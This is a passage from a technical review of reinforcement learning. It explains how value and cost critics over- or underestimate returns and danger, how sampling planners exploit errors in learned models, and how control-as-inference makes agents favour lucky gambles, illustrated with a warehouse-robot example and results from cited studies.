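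STAC had the highest score on four of nine simulated tasks, compared with SAC, a quantile version of SAC and a variant of STAC that takes the lower of two critics instead of penalizing spread. It beat that variant on eight tasks. This comparison favors STAC somewhat, because the lower of two critics has a fixed strength, while Özalp tuned β and other settings for each task. The choice of β mattered a great deal:

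| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,132 | 2,643 | 3,364 |
| Ant | 5,264 | 6,907 | 4,834 |
| Swimmer | 104 | 70 | 46 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 157 | −78 |

Özalp set wind and turbulence to the maximum in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Any penalty above 0.125 clearly lowered the score. The agent cannot avoid the wind, so the penalty may have made every way of landing look bad.

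To test for risk aversion, Özalp trained agents to move a point toward a target with a circular danger zone in the way. At the center of the zone, each step carried a 10% chance of losing 10 points. The average loss per step was therefore 1 point, with a standard deviation of 3, so β = 0.5 adds a penalty of about 1.5. The straight path through the zone had the highest average return. Agents took that path when β was low and increasingly went around the zone as β rose. Özalp trained only one agent per setting, so the test illustrates the effect but doesn't measure its size.

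Unlike truncation, this penalty treats rare losses and rare gains alike. With β = 0.25 and an accurate critic, it lowers the dock shortcut's score from 2 to −3.4, so the robot takes the longer route. But the penalty, like the gap between two critics, gives no protection if the data contain no falls.

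## Errors near hazards: noisy low-value regions and underestimated costs

The effect of an overestimate depends on where it occurs. If an agent overestimates the value of a region with noisy rewards, it goes there more often, which helps if the region is good and hurts if it is dangerous. A penalty on uncertain or variable returns can make the agent more cautious everywhere, even where caution prevents no harm.

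### How the same bias can help or hurt

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Maxmin Q-learning* with a small decision problem. The agent first chooses between going left and going right. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with eight actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward between m − 1 and m + 1. The mean reward is m for all eight, so the agent should go left if m is positive and right if it is negative.

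Suppose m is −0.1 and the agent has tried each of the eight actions ten times.

1. A single reward has a standard deviation of 0.58, so an average of ten has a standard error of 0.18.
2. The highest of eight such averages exceeds m by 1.42 standard errors on average, or 0.26.
3. Q-learning uses this highest average as the value of the branch, which makes going left look worth 0.16.
4. Since 0.16 is more than 0, the agent goes left and loses 0.1 per episode on average.

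The inflation falls to 0.1 only after the agent has tried each action about 68 times. If m is +0.1 instead, an inflation of 0.26 makes the branch look worth 0.36, and the agent correctly goes left. An underestimate of 0.26 would make this good branch look worth −0.16. The agent would then go right and get no more data about the branch except through random exploration, as in the hot stove effect.

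Lan and colleagues tested both cases, averaging over 5,000 runs. When the branch was good (m = +0.1), Q-learning learned the best policy fastest, while double Q-learning underestimated the branch and settled on a worse policy. When the branch was bad (m = −0.1), every method eventually learned to avoid it, but double Q-learning did so fastest. The hot stove effect may again explain double Q-learning's underestimation, since all eight actions are equally good.

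Overestimation only delayed the right choice here, and each mistake did little harm. Mistakes near a hazard can do far more. Suppose eight routes run along the loading dock, each with the shortcut's 5% chance of a fall per trip. After the warehouse robot has made ten trips on each route, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one still looks safe because the robot has never fallen on it, compared with 60% for a single route. After fifty trips on each, the chance for the eight routes is still 47%, and the robot has fallen about 20 times in total.

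### Adjusting the bias

Lan and colleagues' algorithm, Maxmin Q-learning, lets the designer choose the bias. It keeps N tables of estimates and takes the lowest of the N estimates for each action. The target then uses the highest of these minimums. If all M actions are equally good and every estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −τ and τ, the target's average error is

γ × τ × (1 − 2t)

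where t is the product of i/(i + 1/N) for every i from 1 to M. With one table, this is the formula that Thrun and Schwartz derived for Q-learning. For eight actions and a discount factor of 1, it gives:

| Number of tables (N) | Average error of the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.78τ |
| 2 | +0.40τ |
| 4 | −0.06τ |
| 8 | −0.44τ |

Four tables almost remove the bias, though τ grows with N because the tables share the data. But the least biased setting did not learn fastest. A single table did best in the good branch, while in the bad branch, Maxmin agents with more tables did better than those with fewer. To choose the best N, the designer would need to know whether the branch is good, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

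*Balanced Q-learning* (Karimpanal, Le and colleagues, 2021) explains why the best bias depends on the region. An estimate moves from its starting value toward its targets, so it reaches the true value sooner if the targets overshoot that value. Suppose a state near the edge of the dock is truly worth −100, the first estimate is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. After ten updates with correct targets, the estimate is −65. With targets 20 too low, it is −78, which is closer to the true value. Targets that are too high help in the same way in a good region where the initial estimate is too low. But the bias has to fade, or the estimate near the edge will pass −100 and settle at −120.

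Their algorithm adjusts the bias during learning. It mixes the best and worst estimates in the next state:

target = r + γ × [β × highest estimate + (1 − β) × lowest estimate]

The balance β starts at 1, as in Q-learning. The algorithm raises β for the next update when the target exceeds the current estimate and reduces it when the target is lower.

This method can also undervalue a state when its action estimates are accurate. Suppose the robot reaches a junction beside the edge and correctly estimates that driving on safely returns 6 and driving off returns −100. With β = 0.9, the junction's value is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, although a robot that always takes its best action would get 6 there. The robot therefore avoids the junction even if it would never drive off the edge. This makes sense for a robot that sometimes acts at random, but otherwise it gives up reward. Karimpanal and colleagues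 acknowledge that their method settles on more risk-averse values than Q-learning and may not maximize reward.

### Why cost critics underestimate danger

Many safety methods keep harm separate from reward. For example, the robot might incur a cost of 1 for each minute it spends too close to the edge, with a limit of 25 per shift. A cost critic estimates the total future cost, and the agent tries to maximize reward while keeping its average cost within the limit. A common method gives each action the score

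reward estimate − λ × (cost estimate − limit)

where λ is a penalty weight that the agent adjusts as it learns. The weight rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is under the limit.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximization bias is reversed for cost estimates. When λ, the weight on cost, is above zero, the agent favors actions with low cost estimates, so it tends to pick those whose costs it has underestimated. Suppose every exit from a junction has a true future cost of 6, and the agent estimates the costs as 4, 5 and 9. The lowest estimate is 2 too low, and bootstrap targets pass that error back to earlier states.

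The underestimation gets worse as the agent puts more weight on cost. Suppose it chooses among ten equally good actions, and its reward and cost estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen action then has these average errors:

| Penalty weight (λ) | Reward estimate too high by | Cost estimate too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.46 |

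With λ = 1, both errors make the chosen action look better than it is. Raising λ to 3 makes the agent overestimate the reward less but underestimate the danger more.

### Why the level of a cost estimate matters

Wu and colleagues stress that a uniform error does more harm in cost estimates than in reward estimates, because the agent also compares costs with a limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot's policy has a true cost of 30, but the critic estimates 20. The penalty weight should rise, but it falls toward zero, so training penalizes the robot less and less for going near the edge. Lowering every cost estimate by 10 has the same effect on the penalty weight as raising the limit to 35. The parked robot made the same kind of mistake when it compared inflated estimates with the known value of staying put.

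Wu and colleagues measured cost underestimation in SAC-Lag, which adds a cost critic and a penalty weight to the SAC algorithm. They compared its cost estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes. On two example tasks, SAC-Lag severely underestimated its costs and did poorly at staying within the cost limit.

The level of a cost estimate also matters when an agent uses it to explore. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, which shortens an exploratory step if the predicted cost would exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the estimated cost is 20 and a full step toward higher reward would add 10. COX-Q takes half the step. If the true cost was already 25, that half step raises it to 30, over the limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan warn that COX-Q cannot control the cost of exploration effectively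 when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

To counter underestimated costs, COX-Q drops the lowest atoms from its predicted cost distribution, whereas TQC drops the highest atoms from its predicted return distribution. Like TQC's truncation, this gives little protection against rare accidents, because the dropped atoms represent outcomes without an accident.

### A memory of unsafe states

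Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for cost underestimation in two other algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. CPO limits how far each update can move the policy and is designed to keep the new policy within the cost limit. PID Lagrangian adjusts the penalty weight with a rule from control engineering. The researchers measured the true costs by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaging the discounted costs. Both algorithms consistently underestimated these costs in several environments. Gao and colleagues describe the gap as significant but plot it without giving numbers.

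Noise and minimization may not be the only reasons the critic underestimates costs. Costs are never negative, so a critic whose estimates start near zero will underestimate them until it has learned enough. Estimates can also be too low if the policy becomes more dangerous during training and the critic is slow to adjust. The comparison with true costs shows that the estimates were too low, but not how much each cause contributed.

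Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, adds an extra cost near places where the agent has already incurred one:

1. A memory stores compressed descriptions of the unsafe states that the previous policy visited.
2. For each new state, MICE finds the ten nearest states in the memory. Each has a similarity of 0.001/(distance² + 0.001), and the extra cost is the square root of the sum of the ten similarities.
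3. The cost critic trains on the real cost, plus β times the extra cost, plus its discounted estimate of what follows.

Before rescaling, the extra cost is 3.0 if all ten neighbors are 0.01 away, 0.95 if they are 0.1 away, and 0.1 if they are 1 away. The memory raises the estimated cost mainly near hazards the agent has already met, and it gives no warning of a hazard unlike those. For tasks where sampling unsafe states is too expensive, such as driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records.

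MICE adjusts β by comparing its estimates with observed costs:

new β = γⁿ × [β − α × (estimate − observed cost) / extra cost]

with a minimum of zero. Here α is the learning rate and n is the number of updates. If the estimate is too low, the bracket increases β. The factor γⁿ makes the correction fade, which the proof of convergence needs. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500, whether or not the critic still underestimates.

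The researchers added MICE to both algorithms and tested it on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They trained each agent for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. MICE's cost estimates were much higher than those of the original algorithms, and their error approached zero. Agents trained with MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training on the running tasks and exceeded it much less than other methods on the navigation tasks. Their rewards were similar to or better than those of the other methods, except in some cases where a competitor earned more by exceeding the limit. Gao and colleagues give the violations and rewards only as curves too. Agents that stayed within the limit could still have had accidents, because it allows an average cost of up to 25.

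### Conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately overestimate danger. Their critic predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. It learns only from a signal that says whether a failure has occurred. Training uses the penalty from CQL with its sign reversed, which in a table gives

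new estimate = target + α × (policy's share / data's share − 1)

Suppose 10% of the recorded trips used the shortcut, none of them included a fall, and the current policy takes the shortcut half the time. With α = 0.02, the estimated risk rises from 0 to 8%, which is above the true 5%. The penalty can thus raise the estimated risk even when the data contain no falls, whereas a penalty for disagreement between critics has no effect if the critics all agree. But a safe action that is just as rare in the data gets the same increase. The penalty also disappears if the robot keeps taking the shortcut until half the recorded trips use it.

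The agent uses the critic to update its policy and to screen its actions. Before acting, it draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none meets the safety threshold. This screening can reintroduce the optimizer's curse. If 100 actions were equally risky and their risk estimates had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the lowest estimate would be 5 points too low on average. Estimates for similar actions probably share much of their error, which would make the effect smaller.

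Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps and pushing a block without toppling it. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. CPO and a method with 20 safety critics also eventually came close to zero failures, but much later than the conservative critic. The researchers reported the failure counts only in plots.

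A stricter threshold reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with a threshold of zero, the agent still failed quite a few times, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the critic early in training. An agent that learns only from failures also has to fail at least a few times. Giving the agent 1,000 examples that people had labeled safe or unsafe significantly lowered the failure rate in the car task.

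The researchers also proved a limit on the probability of failure, but its worst-case version does not apply to their experiments. It requires the critic to overestimate risk by more than

2 × √(2δ) × γ / (1 − γ)

where δ limits how far each update can move the policy. With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 28, although the critic's estimates cannot exceed 1.

### Upper bounds on cost

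Another way to make a cost critic cautious is to train several and add a penalty for disagreement:

upper bound = mean cost estimate + k × standard deviation of the estimates

Adding k standard deviations to the critics' mean cost estimate gives an upper bound that mirrors the pessimistic estimate of reward. If three critics estimate costs of 4, 5 and 9, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.16. The upper bound is 7.1 with k = 0.5 and 10.3 with k = 2. Under a limit of 8, the agent would accept the action with k = 0.5 and treat it as unsafe with k = 2.

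Wu and colleagues combine such a bound with a penalty that reacts faster to violations. The ordinary penalty weight λ changes gradually, so it may still be small when costs suddenly rise. Their algorithm, CAL, replaces it in the policy update with

λ + c × (upper bound − limit)

or zero if that is negative, where c sets the strength. With λ = 2, c = 0.5 and a limit of 25, an upper bound of 30 raises the weight to 4.5 at once, and an upper bound of 22 lowers it to 0.5. On two example tasks, costs and rewards fluctuated much less than with the upper bound alone. Wu and colleagues argue that a steadier policy also collects more data about the actions it actually takes. The critics then agree more, and the agent becomes less cautious where it has learned enough.

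An offline agent cannot collect such data. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use the upper bound to decide what each training step should do. If the bound is well below the limit, their algorithm, DRCORL, improves only the reward. If it is well above, DRCORL only reduces the cost. In between, it combines the two updates and removes the conflict between them.

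They compared DRCORL with other offline methods on four simulated robots. BCQ-Lag uses an adjustable penalty weight, and CPQ assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions. The table gives each method's reward on a normalized scale, followed by its cost, where anything above 1 exceeds the limit:

| Robot | DRCORL | BCQ-Lag | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88; 0.89 | 0.99; 8.40 | −1.01; 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86; 0.00 | 1.06; 63.94 | 0.71; 14.70 |
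| Hopper | 0.68; 0.79 | 0.81; 14.92 | 0.57; 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 0.74; 0.30 | 0.80; 0.07 | 0.08; 0.96 |

Only DRCORL stayed within the limit on all four tasks. CPQ's caution eliminated nearly all its reward on Ant and Walker2d, yet it still far exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah. These results do not show how much the upper bound contributed, because DRCORL also keeps its policy close to the recorded behavior.

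### Does correcting the bias make agents safer, or does added caution?

All these methods raise cost estimates, so fewer violations could mean either that the estimates became more accurate or that the agent kept a larger safety margin. Gao and colleagues argue that MICE does more than add caution. When they replaced its memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, rewards fell. Violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3, so a larger margin did not reliably make the agent safer. These results are evidence that the location of the extra cost matters. But adding cost near past violations is still caution, even if it is better targeted than a constant.

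Their own theorem points to a safety margin as well. It bounds the new policy's true cost by

limit − total extra cost + an allowance for the size of the update

If the extra cost totals 5, MICE in effect tightens the limit from 25 to 20, even when the critic is already accurate. Li and colleagues, who developed COX-Q, say MICE's critic conservatively overestimates risk. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, however, the error approached zero, which suggests that any such overestimation does not last.

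A comparison with a simpler correction gives the bias explanation some support. Gao and colleagues trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, whereas TD3 uses the lower of two estimates for reward. On two navigation tasks, this reduced underestimation but did not eliminate it, and the agent stayed within the cost limit less well than with MICE. MICE was therefore both more accurate and safer, but the two methods also differ in where they raise cost estimates, so accuracy may not explain all of the difference in safety.

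Wu and colleagues came closest to changing the bias alone. Before adding the faster penalty, they replaced SAC-Lag's cost estimate with the upper bound, using k = 2. The agent went from underestimating its costs to overestimating them, and it kept to the limit better. But the change reversed the bias rather than removing it, and it also steered the agent away from actions with uncertain costs.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for the conservative safety critic and found nearly the same performance with each. If the amount of overestimation were what made the agent safer, a hundredfold difference in the weight should probably have mattered more. The action screening and the small policy updates may account for much of the improvement.

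A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied only the bias in an agent's estimates and counted the resulting accidents. Such an experiment could give CPO the true costs in a small simulated task, then add errors of a chosen size near the hazards while keeping the cost limit and the exploration rule fixed. A second group of agents could use accurate costs with a lower limit. If this group had as few accidents and earned as much reward as agents with accurate costs and the original limit, a safety margin would be as good an explanation as the removal of bias.

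## Planners that search through learned models and values

The agents described so far compare the actions available in the current state. A planner compares whole sequences of actions, using a learned model of the environment to predict where each sequence leads. It may score thousands of sequences before every step, so it is likely to find some that its model or its critic overrates.

### How a sampling planner works

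Before each step, a sampling planner does the following:

1. It proposes many short sequences of actions.
2. It simulates each sequence in the learned model and adds up the discounted rewards.
3. It adds the critic's estimate for the state where the sequence ends. This terminal value stands for everything beyond the planning horizon.
4. It executes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, then plans again from the state it actually reaches.

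Suppose the warehouse robot scores a plan that drives for three minutes and ends at a junction the critic values at 9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the score is −1 − 0.99 − 0.98 + 0.97 × 9 = 5.76. If the junction is truly worth 6, the score should be 2.85, so the critic's overestimate of 3 raises the score by 2.91.

TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots, plans three steps ahead. It draws 512 action sequences, including 24 from a learned policy, then shifts its sampling toward the best 64 and draws again. It scores about 3,000 sequences over six rounds before executing one action.

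### How search finds the model's errors

The optimizer's curse applies to plans just as it does to single actions. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, prove this for a planner whose model is unbiased for every fixed plan. They also show that the planner's regret is at most

error of the chosen plan − error of the best plan

where the error is the predicted value minus the true one. If the robot overrates the dock shortcut by 5 and estimates the longer route correctly, the bound is 5, and the actual loss is 4.

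If 512 plans were equally good and their scores had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score would be about 3 too high. Similar plans share much of their error, which reduces this figure. A few plans with very large errors can cause a bigger problem. Suppose the robot's records contain no falls, so its model predicts that it can drive straight across the gap between two docks. One random plan in 200 crosses the gap, and any such plan gets the highest score because it is the shortest. The robot finds one of these plans 10% of the time when it samples 20 candidates and 92% of the time when it samples 512.

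*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a planner exploits its model in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot navigates by camera images. The planner repeatedly adjusted its plans to bring their predicted end points closer to the goal. The researchers then executed the plans from saved states and measured how far the real end points were from the goal, using the model's own scale of distance. The first 10 adjustments reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 it was 23.4. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the predicted and real distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

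The model also ranked eight plans at each of 300 states. It picked the best plan 12% of the time among those from long searches, about as often as chance, and 27% of the time among recorded action sequences. Search still helped somewhat, because the plan picked from the searches ended closer to the goal (24.3) than the one picked from the records (30.1), in which the robots had often been heading elsewhere.

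### More candidates and longer horizons

Extra search often does not improve performance. Liu and colleagues gave the maze planner five times as many starting candidates at its lowest level, and its success rate went from 72% to 70%. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) reports that keeping 256 partial plans instead of 32 did not help either.

*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) varied the number of times an agent updated its plan during a single planning decision in a block-pushing task. The agent succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates, and 7 with 12 updates. In both cases that changed from success to failure, the plan that failed had a better predicted score than the one that succeeded. Both cases came from the same scene, so this is weak evidence that extra planning is generally harmful. Considering more candidate plans can help when the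 scores are reliable. In *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (2025), a driving agent that looked one step ahead did better as it imagined more trajectories.

A longer horizon makes the plan depend less on the critic and more on the model. With a discount factor of 0.99, the terminal value has a weight of 0.97 after three steps and 0.74 after thirty. But if the model's error in the robot's position grows by 5 centimeters per step, it reaches 15 centimeters after three steps and a meter after twenty, which is enough to make a plan that goes over the edge look safe.

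The best horizon therefore depends on the task. In *HaM-World* (2026), it was between 6 and 14 steps on four tasks. At 20 steps, the return on three of them was 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's standard horizon. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), however, extending the horizon from 5 to 30 steps raised the success rate from 23% to 36%, even though the planner never observed the real outcomes. Observing them and replanning after every step raised the success rate to 52%.

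A model's one-step accuracy may be a poor predictor of how well it supports a search. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three models with one-step errors of 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12 on a long navigation task. The planner succeeded in 80% of episodes with the least accurate model, and in 14% and 26% with the others. This may be because the more accurate models made the planner commit to extreme actions.

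### Why TD-MPC2's estimates stay too high

The terminal value can be wrong by far more than the robot's 3 points. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates for starting states with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the agent followed its learned policy without the planner.

| Task | Dimensions of the action | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
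| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

On the harder tasks, the error did not shrink toward zero with training. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between two policies. The planner chooses the actions that enter the training data, but the critic's bootstrap targets use the learned policy's actions.

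Suppose the learned policy would turn toward the edge of the dock at some junction, and the critic wrongly values that turn at 9. The planner looks further ahead, finds a better route and never takes the turn. The agent therefore collects no data about the turn, so the 9 stays in the training targets and inflates the estimates for earlier states. An agent that followed the learned policy would correct the error quickly, but it would have to drive toward the edge to do so.

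Looking ahead gives little guaranteed protection against value errors. Lin and colleagues prove that planning multiplies the worst-case effect of these errors by at most γ^(H−1), where γ is the discount factor and H is the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of three, the guaranteed reduction is only about 2%.

Their correction keeps the learned policy close to the planner. The policy trains to maximize

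value estimate + β × log-probability of the action under the planner

plus a small bonus for randomness. Suppose the planner's choice of a steering angle is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and β is 1. An angle 0.3 away from the planner's average then scores 4.5 less than the average itself. Leaving aside how the method rescales its estimates, the policy prefers that angle only if the critic values it more than 4.5 higher. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation.

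The constraint greatly reduced overestimation on all four tasks. On the humanoid benchmark, it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return after two million steps. On seven other tasks, the average gain was small and came mainly from the simulated dog. A policy that only imitated the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tested it, which suggests that staying close to the planner's actions matters more than seeking high estimates.

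These results concern return. Lin and colleagues observed that their robots moved cautiously while TD-MPC2's made exaggerated movements, but they did not count falls. The constraint also does not restrict the planner's search, so the planner can still exploit errors in the model.

### Why a second team measured underestimation

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) repeated the measurement on a task where the simulated dog has to run. TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training but underestimated them by the end, and its errors were smaller than those Lin and colleagues had found.

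They then had TD-MPC2's critics score the actions of a stronger policy. It came from BMPC, an extension of TD-MPC2 whose learned policy imitates its planner. On the running task, BMPC's policy earned 670 without a planner. TD-MPC2's own policy earned 89, or 358 with the planner's help. Spieler and Behnke tested critics from two versions of TD-MPC2, one that used the planner during training and one that did not:

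| Measured by | Planner used in training | Policy scored | Value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | The agent's own | 15% to 2,159% too high |
| Spieler and Behnke | Yes | The agent's own | Too high early, too low late |
| Spieler and Behnke | No | The agent's own | Small errors |
| Spieler and Behnke | Yes | BMPC's | Too low |
| Spieler and Behnke | No | BMPC's | Much too low, and almost the same for every episode |

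The planner can reduce underestimation while causing overestimation. It collects data about good actions that the learned policy would not have found, so the critic underrates a strong policy less. But it leaves the learned policy's own actions untested, so the critic may overrate them. The third row fits this explanation, since an agent that trains without a planner collects data with its own policy. The late underestimation in the second row does not fit, and Spieler and Behnke say the mechanism may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

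Part of the underestimation of BMPC may not be an error. TD-MPC2's critic estimates the return if TD-MPC2's own policy takes over after the first action, but that estimate was compared with the return when BMPC's much better policy continued to the end.

### Ensembles and penalties for disagreement

One of the older corrections trains several models and averages each plan's score over them. PETS (2018) is the standard example, and *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) still scores plans this way and adds a terminal value. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the highest score among 512 equally good plans is too high by about 1.4 instead of 3. But if none of the models was trained on falls, all five may predict that the robot can cross the gap.

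Two offline methods from 2020 also penalize uncertainty. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. If its models' predictions for an action differ too much, MOReL treats that action as leading to a heavily penalized end state.

Dream-MPC applies a similar penalty to disagreement among five critics. At each step of a plan, and again at its end, it subtracts

0.01 × mean estimate × standard deviation of the estimates

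With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, the penalty is 2 per step, or 8 for a three-step plan. The formula includes the mean to adjust the penalty to the scale of each task, but this causes a problem near hazards. If the critics expect a loss and the mean is −50, the formula adds 2 per step, which rewards the plan for disagreement among the critics.

Spieler and Behnke also added this penalty to TD-MPC2 after training, and the average result fell on all three benchmarks. On one it fell from 657 to 652, and on another the success rate fell from 67% to 62%. On the humanoid benchmark, the average return fell from 761 to 166, almost entirely because of one reaching task. Without that task, TD-MPC2's average fell from 150 to 133, while BMPC's rose from 289 to 370.

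Disagreement was nonetheless a good warning sign of low return. In BMPC's episodes on the running task, the correlation between disagreement and return was −0.88 when the agent used TD-MPC2's type of planner. A low return in these tasks can mean that the robot fell or merely that it moved slowly, so the correlation is not direct evidence about safety.

### Keeping plans near the data

A planner can also avoid its model's errors by considering only plans similar to those in the data. In the maze, Liu and colleagues trained a generator on recorded trips to propose plans for a given goal. Using the model to choose among 100 proposals led to a final distance of 20.2 from the goal, closer than gradient search came at any length they tested. The share of predicted intermediate goals that lay inside walls fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, though this figure doesn't count actual collisions.

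*Mind the Gap* (2026) restricted a similar planner's high-level search to actions that the data support. The success rate rose from 38.7% to 48.7% on one set of goals and from 15.3% to 32.7% on a more distant set. Both higher figures come from the best configuration in a sweep, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates them somewhat. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that sampling plans around a robot's usual actions reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it.

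MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games by searching in a learned model, gets similar protection from its learned policy. During the search, each action gets a bonus of about

1.25 × policy's probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

After 100 total visits, an untried action gets a bonus of 6.3 if the policy assigns it a probability of 50%, and 0.13 if the probability is 1%. The search therefore spends little time on actions to which the policy assigns a low probability.

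In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared the rewards that MuZero's model predicted for short action sequences with the real rewards in three games. The errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to take. In two of the games, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, so searching with such a model may not reveal that those policies are better. The games were deterministic, so the errors can't have come from treating chance events as choices. The study measured only the size of the errors, not their direction, so it doesn't show that MuZero overestimates.

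They then removed the policy's influence on the search and replaced MuZero's value estimates with simulated play in its learned model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than a search with a perfect model. When the policy guided the search, planning improved on the policy alone to a limited extent in two games.

Keeping a planner close to familiar actions limits the harm from inaccurate value estimates, but it also limits what planning can gain. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a robot chose among 16 candidate action sequences. It succeeded 51.6% of the time when it chose by learned value, compared with 50.2% for a random choice and 59.4% for a perfect one.

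### Planners near real hazards

A few studies count accidents as well as return. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to a part of the model that determined which goal the agent pursued. The agent walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, although the model's total prediction error did not indicate the danger. The planner looked only one step ahead, so model errors can cause accidents even without extensive search.

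*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested planners on two navigation tasks in which the first contact with a hazard ended the episode. The planners had to keep the robot's predicted distance from hazards above a safety margin. Two sampling planners that drew about 65,000 sequences per round each hit a hazard in 25% of episodes. Younger's planner, which drew 512 sequences per round and then refined the result by constrained optimization, hit a hazard in 21% of episodes, a difference that could be due to chance.

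The size of the margin had a larger effect. On the easier task, increasing it from zero to half a meter reduced the accident rate of Younger's planner from 57% to 7%, but the return, which peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 10 centimeters, fell to 0.6. On the harder task, the accident rate fell from 37% to 13% and then rose to 43% at the widest margin, where the planner often found no plan that satisfied the constraint.

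The models overestimated return for every planner, but 93% to 98% of accidents followed a plan that the model had already marked as violating the margin. The planners had no emergency maneuver to fall back on. An earlier plan whose return the model overestimated may still have put the robot in that position. Longer horizons coincided with fewer accidents, but Younger trained a separate model for each horizon, so differences between the models may explain this.

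Qu and colleagues address the lack of accidents in the data by letting partially trained drivers crash in a simulator and having an expert label what they should have done at each moment. Their driving planner learns to predict collisions from these records. For each plan, it averages over the steps the probability that a collision has already happened, then subtracts 50 times that average from the plan's estimated return. A collision certain to happen at the first step lowers the estimate by 50, about the entire return of a good plan, and one halfway through lowers it by 25. In the warehouse, staged falls could teach the model that the robot cannot cross the gap.

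In their main results, the planner had the highest route completion and reward of the methods they compared. They also report that every type of collision became rarer when the planner kept updating its reward and collision predictions from its own driving. The updates made its predictions more accurate in general, so the reduction can't be attributed to less overestimation alone.

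## Agents that treat luck as something they control

The planners described so far went wrong because their models or critics were inaccurate. An agent with a perfect model and unlimited data can also choose bad gambles if it assumes that it will succeed and works backward to its actions, because it then plans as though chance events will turn out the way it needs. Its choices can resemble those of an agent that ranks options by an upper quantile of their returns, even if nobody designed it to prefer high returns.

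### Control as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes an approach that turns planning into a question about probabilities. The agent supposes that it will succeed and asks which action it would then most likely have taken. Each step gets a yes-or-no variable that marks it as optimal, and the probability of "yes" is e^r, where r is the reward. This requires rewards of zero or less, which subtracting a constant from all of them can ensure. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action, on the condition that every step is optimal. In this calculation, the score of an action is

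Q = r + log E[exp V]

where V is the score of the next state and E averages over the possible next states. If only one next state is possible, the formula reduces to r + V, as in ordinary planning. If there are several, the best one tends to dominate.

Suppose a gamble leads to a state worth 5 with 10% probability and to one worth −10 with 90% probability. Its average is −8.5, but its score is

log(0.1 × e^5 + 0.9 × e^−10) = 2.70

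which is higher than the score of a sure 1. The agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp Q, so it takes the gamble 85% of the time. A loss of 10,000 instead of 10 would leave the score at 2.70. By the same formula, the warehouse robot's shortcut scores 6.95, ahead of the longer route's 6, no matter how much damage a fall does.

The formula is optimistic because Bayes' rule revises the probability of everything that success depends on, including luck. Given that the agent succeeds, the good outcome of the gamble has a probability of 99.9997%. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can influence the environment but is penalized for departing from the true probabilities. In the example, turning a 10% chance into near certainty carries a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.30, and 5 − 2.30 gives the score of 2.70.

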